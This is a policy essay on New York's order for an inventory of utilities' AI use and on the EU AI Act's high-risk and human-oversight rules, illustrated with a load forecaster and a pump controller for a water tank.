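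The order, as quoted by Utility Dive, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers an ordinary load forecast as well as a chatbot. Read literally, it also covers automatic generation control and perhaps a switch that starts a pump at a set tank level, because the quoted words don't require the system to have learned from data. Two utilities with the same equipment could file lists of very different lengths, depending on how literally they read the definition.

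The regulators name seven weaknesses of AI systems:

- hallucinations, meaning output that the software has made up;
- algorithmic bias;
- lack of transparency;
- risks to private data;
- wrong configuration;
- cyberattack;
- "functional brittleness", which usually means that software works well until conditions change and then fails badly.

PJM's forecast for Christmas 2022 is an example of the last. A load-forecasting model is unlikely to hallucinate the way a chatbot does, but it can be brittle, badly configured or attacked.

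Regulators already knew of some uses of AI. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. National Grid uses a tool from GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority has analysed drone images of trees near its lines. But the commission found that the "actual extent and scope" of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". It plans to judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted" governance frameworks. Until it publishes that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the inventories have established how widely utilities use AI and for what.

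Some of the state's most consequential forecasts are probably outside the order, so the inventory will have gaps whatever the utilities file. New York's grid operator, NYISO, forecasts the state's load and dispatches its power plants, but answers mainly to the federal regulator, FERC. A city department supplies New York City's water, while the commission's authority over water covers private companies.

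The distinction between classical and generative models also doesn't show how much the software may do without a person, which matters most for safety. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use generative AI to write first drafts and "agentic" AI to carry out multi-step processes on its own. Both would probably count as generative in New York, although only the first leaves the next step to a person. A classical model, too, can either inform a forecaster or run a pump. It would help if each entry also showed who acts on the output, how quickly, and what staff do if the software stops.

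### Reconstructing what the software did

An inventory shows which systems a utility has, but an investigator also needs to know what a system did on a particular day. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The article's summary identifies the speaker only as "one expert" and gives no count of utilities, so this opinion can't support a claim about what share of utilities keep good records.

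In *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, Dvorackova (2026) explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, and the model itself may give different results from the same input.

Suppose a forecast for 18:00 was 1,500 MW too low, and an engineer wants to know why three months later. The record would need at least:

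1. the weather forecast, recent load and calendar data that the model received, with the time each arrived;
2. the version of the model and its settings;
3. the forecast it produced;
4. any change that staff made, with the name of the person and the reason;
5. the plan that operators carried out.

With the first two items, the engineer can rerun an ordinary neural network and should get nearly the same number. The engineer can then run a hindcast, like SA Water's, to separate the weather forecast's error from the model's. A language model may give a different answer each time, so a utility that uses one has to save the answer itself, though the saved answer may not show why the model gave it.

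Frequent retraining makes the second item harder. ERCOT, for example, retrains every morning the seven models behind its battery forecast. That creates 2,555 versions a year, and an engineer who has only the latest ones can't reproduce last winter's forecasts.

The forecasts themselves take up little storage. A utility that forecast load at 350 substations for each of the next 36 hours, and updated the forecasts hourly, would produce about 302,000 numbers a day, or less than a gigabyte a year at eight bytes each. Weather maps and satellite images take far more space, but the larger difficulty is usually connecting records that different departments and suppliers keep. EPRI calls data lineage, a record of where data came from and what happened to it, an important prerequisite for trustworthy AI.

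The records also have to distinguish the software's actions from people's. In a survey by the security firm Netwrix, reported by Utility Dive, about three-quarters of organisations did not fully oversee what their AI tools' accounts were doing. The survey covered 1,889 organisations in 60 industries, so it is only weak evidence about utilities in particular.

### When the EU counts a system as high-risk

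The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The entry's effect depends mostly on the term "safety component", which Article 3 defines as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is narrower. It describes systems that directly protect infrastructure, health or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples include a system that monitors water pressure, and it excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

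A load forecast that only informs staff is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because a forecast that is too low causes harm only after staff start too few plants, reserve runs short and emergency measures fail. However, the Act does not exempt advisory software as such. A program that warns operators of dangerous pressure could be a safety component even though a person decides how to respond.

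Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do only preparatory work or don't materially influence decisions. A company that uses this exemption has to document its reasons. A company that provides load forecasting software would have trouble arguing that the forecasts have no material influence, because staff plan from them. It would have a better argument that the software isn't a safety component in the first place.

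Most of the utilities discussed so far are outside the EU, but Elia's reserve model in Belgium and TenneT's GridOptions in the Netherlands are inside it. Both are harder to classify under the AI Act than a load forecast, because reserve protects the grid's frequency and relieving an overload protects a power line. But people and other equipment could still prevent a bad recommendation from causing damage.

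The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The rules generally cover a system put into service before they apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Elia's model dates from 2020, so it might not be covered even if it counts as high-risk.

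### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 requires companies to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
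- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

These rules do not require a person to approve each action, so a pump controller may change speeds all night as long as somebody can supervise and stop it. Because stopping every pump could empty a tank, the controller's "safe state" is more likely to be a return to simple level switches.

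Utilities that use such a system must also, under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers skill and authority, two of the four conditions that make approval useful. The other two, time and independent information, depend on the design, much of which the Act leaves to the companies.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Utilities must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Investigations can take longer than that. FERC and NERC did not publish their inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, which struck in December 2022, until the autumn of 2023. A utility that routinely deletes logs after six months would have to stop deleting them as soon as an event looked serious. Some of the evidence may also be outside the utility's control. Piernot,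 in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that an organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A utility that buys forecasts as a service may have the forecast but not the inputs or the model version, unless its contract gives it access.

### A forecaster and a pump controller under both sets of rules

Suppose an electricity utility uses a neural network to forecast tomorrow's load for its staff, and a water utility uses a learned controller to set pump speeds every five minutes. The controller keeps a 10-million-litre tank between 4 and 9 million litres. One evening it wrongly turns the pumps off when the tank holds 8 million litres and customers are drawing a million litres an hour.

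In one version of this system, a separate level switch starts the pumps when the tank falls to 4 million litres, whatever the controller does, so the mistake lasts four hours and leaves the reserve for fires intact. In the other, only the controller can start the pumps. If nobody notices the mistake, the tank is empty after eight hours, pressure drops and dirty water may enter the pipes.

| | Load forecaster | Pump controller with a separate switch | Pump controller without one |
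| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On New York's inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York requires a person's approval | No | No | No |
| High-risk in the EU | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| EU oversight and logging duties | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, from December 2027 |

The last column is somewhat uncertain. The controller satisfies Article 3 because its failure endangers people, but it seems to fall outside the recital's description because the network can't run without it. A recital can't override an article, so a careful utility would treat the controller as high-risk.

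The EU's approach gives the water utility a good reason to install the switch, which would improve safety more than another report would. But it largely leaves out the load forecaster, which may affect millions of people. New York's inventory includes the forecaster, but no requirement in the published descriptions of the order would show that one pump controller has a backup and the other doesn't.

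### The case for and against more reporting

New York's large utilities have not publicly fought the order. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. A National Grid spokesperson told The News International that the company would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation.

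Sean Burri, an engineer at the US utility Dominion Energy, argues in a personal opinion article for Utility Dive that differing regional rules hinder adoption by utilities. A company operating in several states might have to describe the same model under several definitions. But Burri also wants rules that settle who is accountable for automated decisions.

According to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, regulators have often been reluctant to let utilities recover the cost of AI programmes through electricity prices. Supporters of AI think regulators underestimate how much it can hold down prices. From a utility's point of view, a commission that asks for more paperwork on AI but refuses to let utilities recover its cost discourages even useful projects.

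The paperwork need not take long. If a utility has 200 uses of AI and spends three hours reporting on each one twice a year, the work takes 1,200 hours a year, or about two-thirds of one employee's time. That is a small amount for Con Edison, but a small water company might have nobody who can do the work. Lack of AI expertise was one of the two most common barriers in the water survey. A detailed inventory could also help an attacker find the most useful model to tamper with, so the commission would have to keep parts of it confidential.

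In testimony to the state legislature, the New York Public Service Commission said its core mandate, which dates back nearly 120 years, is to ensure safe and reliable service at just and reasonable rates. It can hardly do that if it doesn't know about a tool that affects reliability. Utilities don't always volunteer this information. Santee Cooper declined to say which processes it would hand to agentic AI, though its chief financial officer told journalists that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift its load by about 100 MW and cost up to $100,000 an hour.

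I think the strongest argument for an inventory is that only a regulator can compare utilities. If six utilities buy load forecasts from the same company, each may have a sensible fallback and still not know that a faulty update would affect all six on the same night. When ERCOT noticed the double holiday correction in December 2022, a regulator with a list of the product's other users could have warned them within hours.

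To provide that benefit, the inventory needs to list product names, versions and a contact for each system, but it doesn't need long descriptions of governance. A shorter form that utilities update whenever they install or retire a system would be more useful in an emergency than a thick report every six months. For the few systems that can move equipment or strongly influence dispatch, the commission could then ask for error records, override logs and the date the utility last tested operating without the software.
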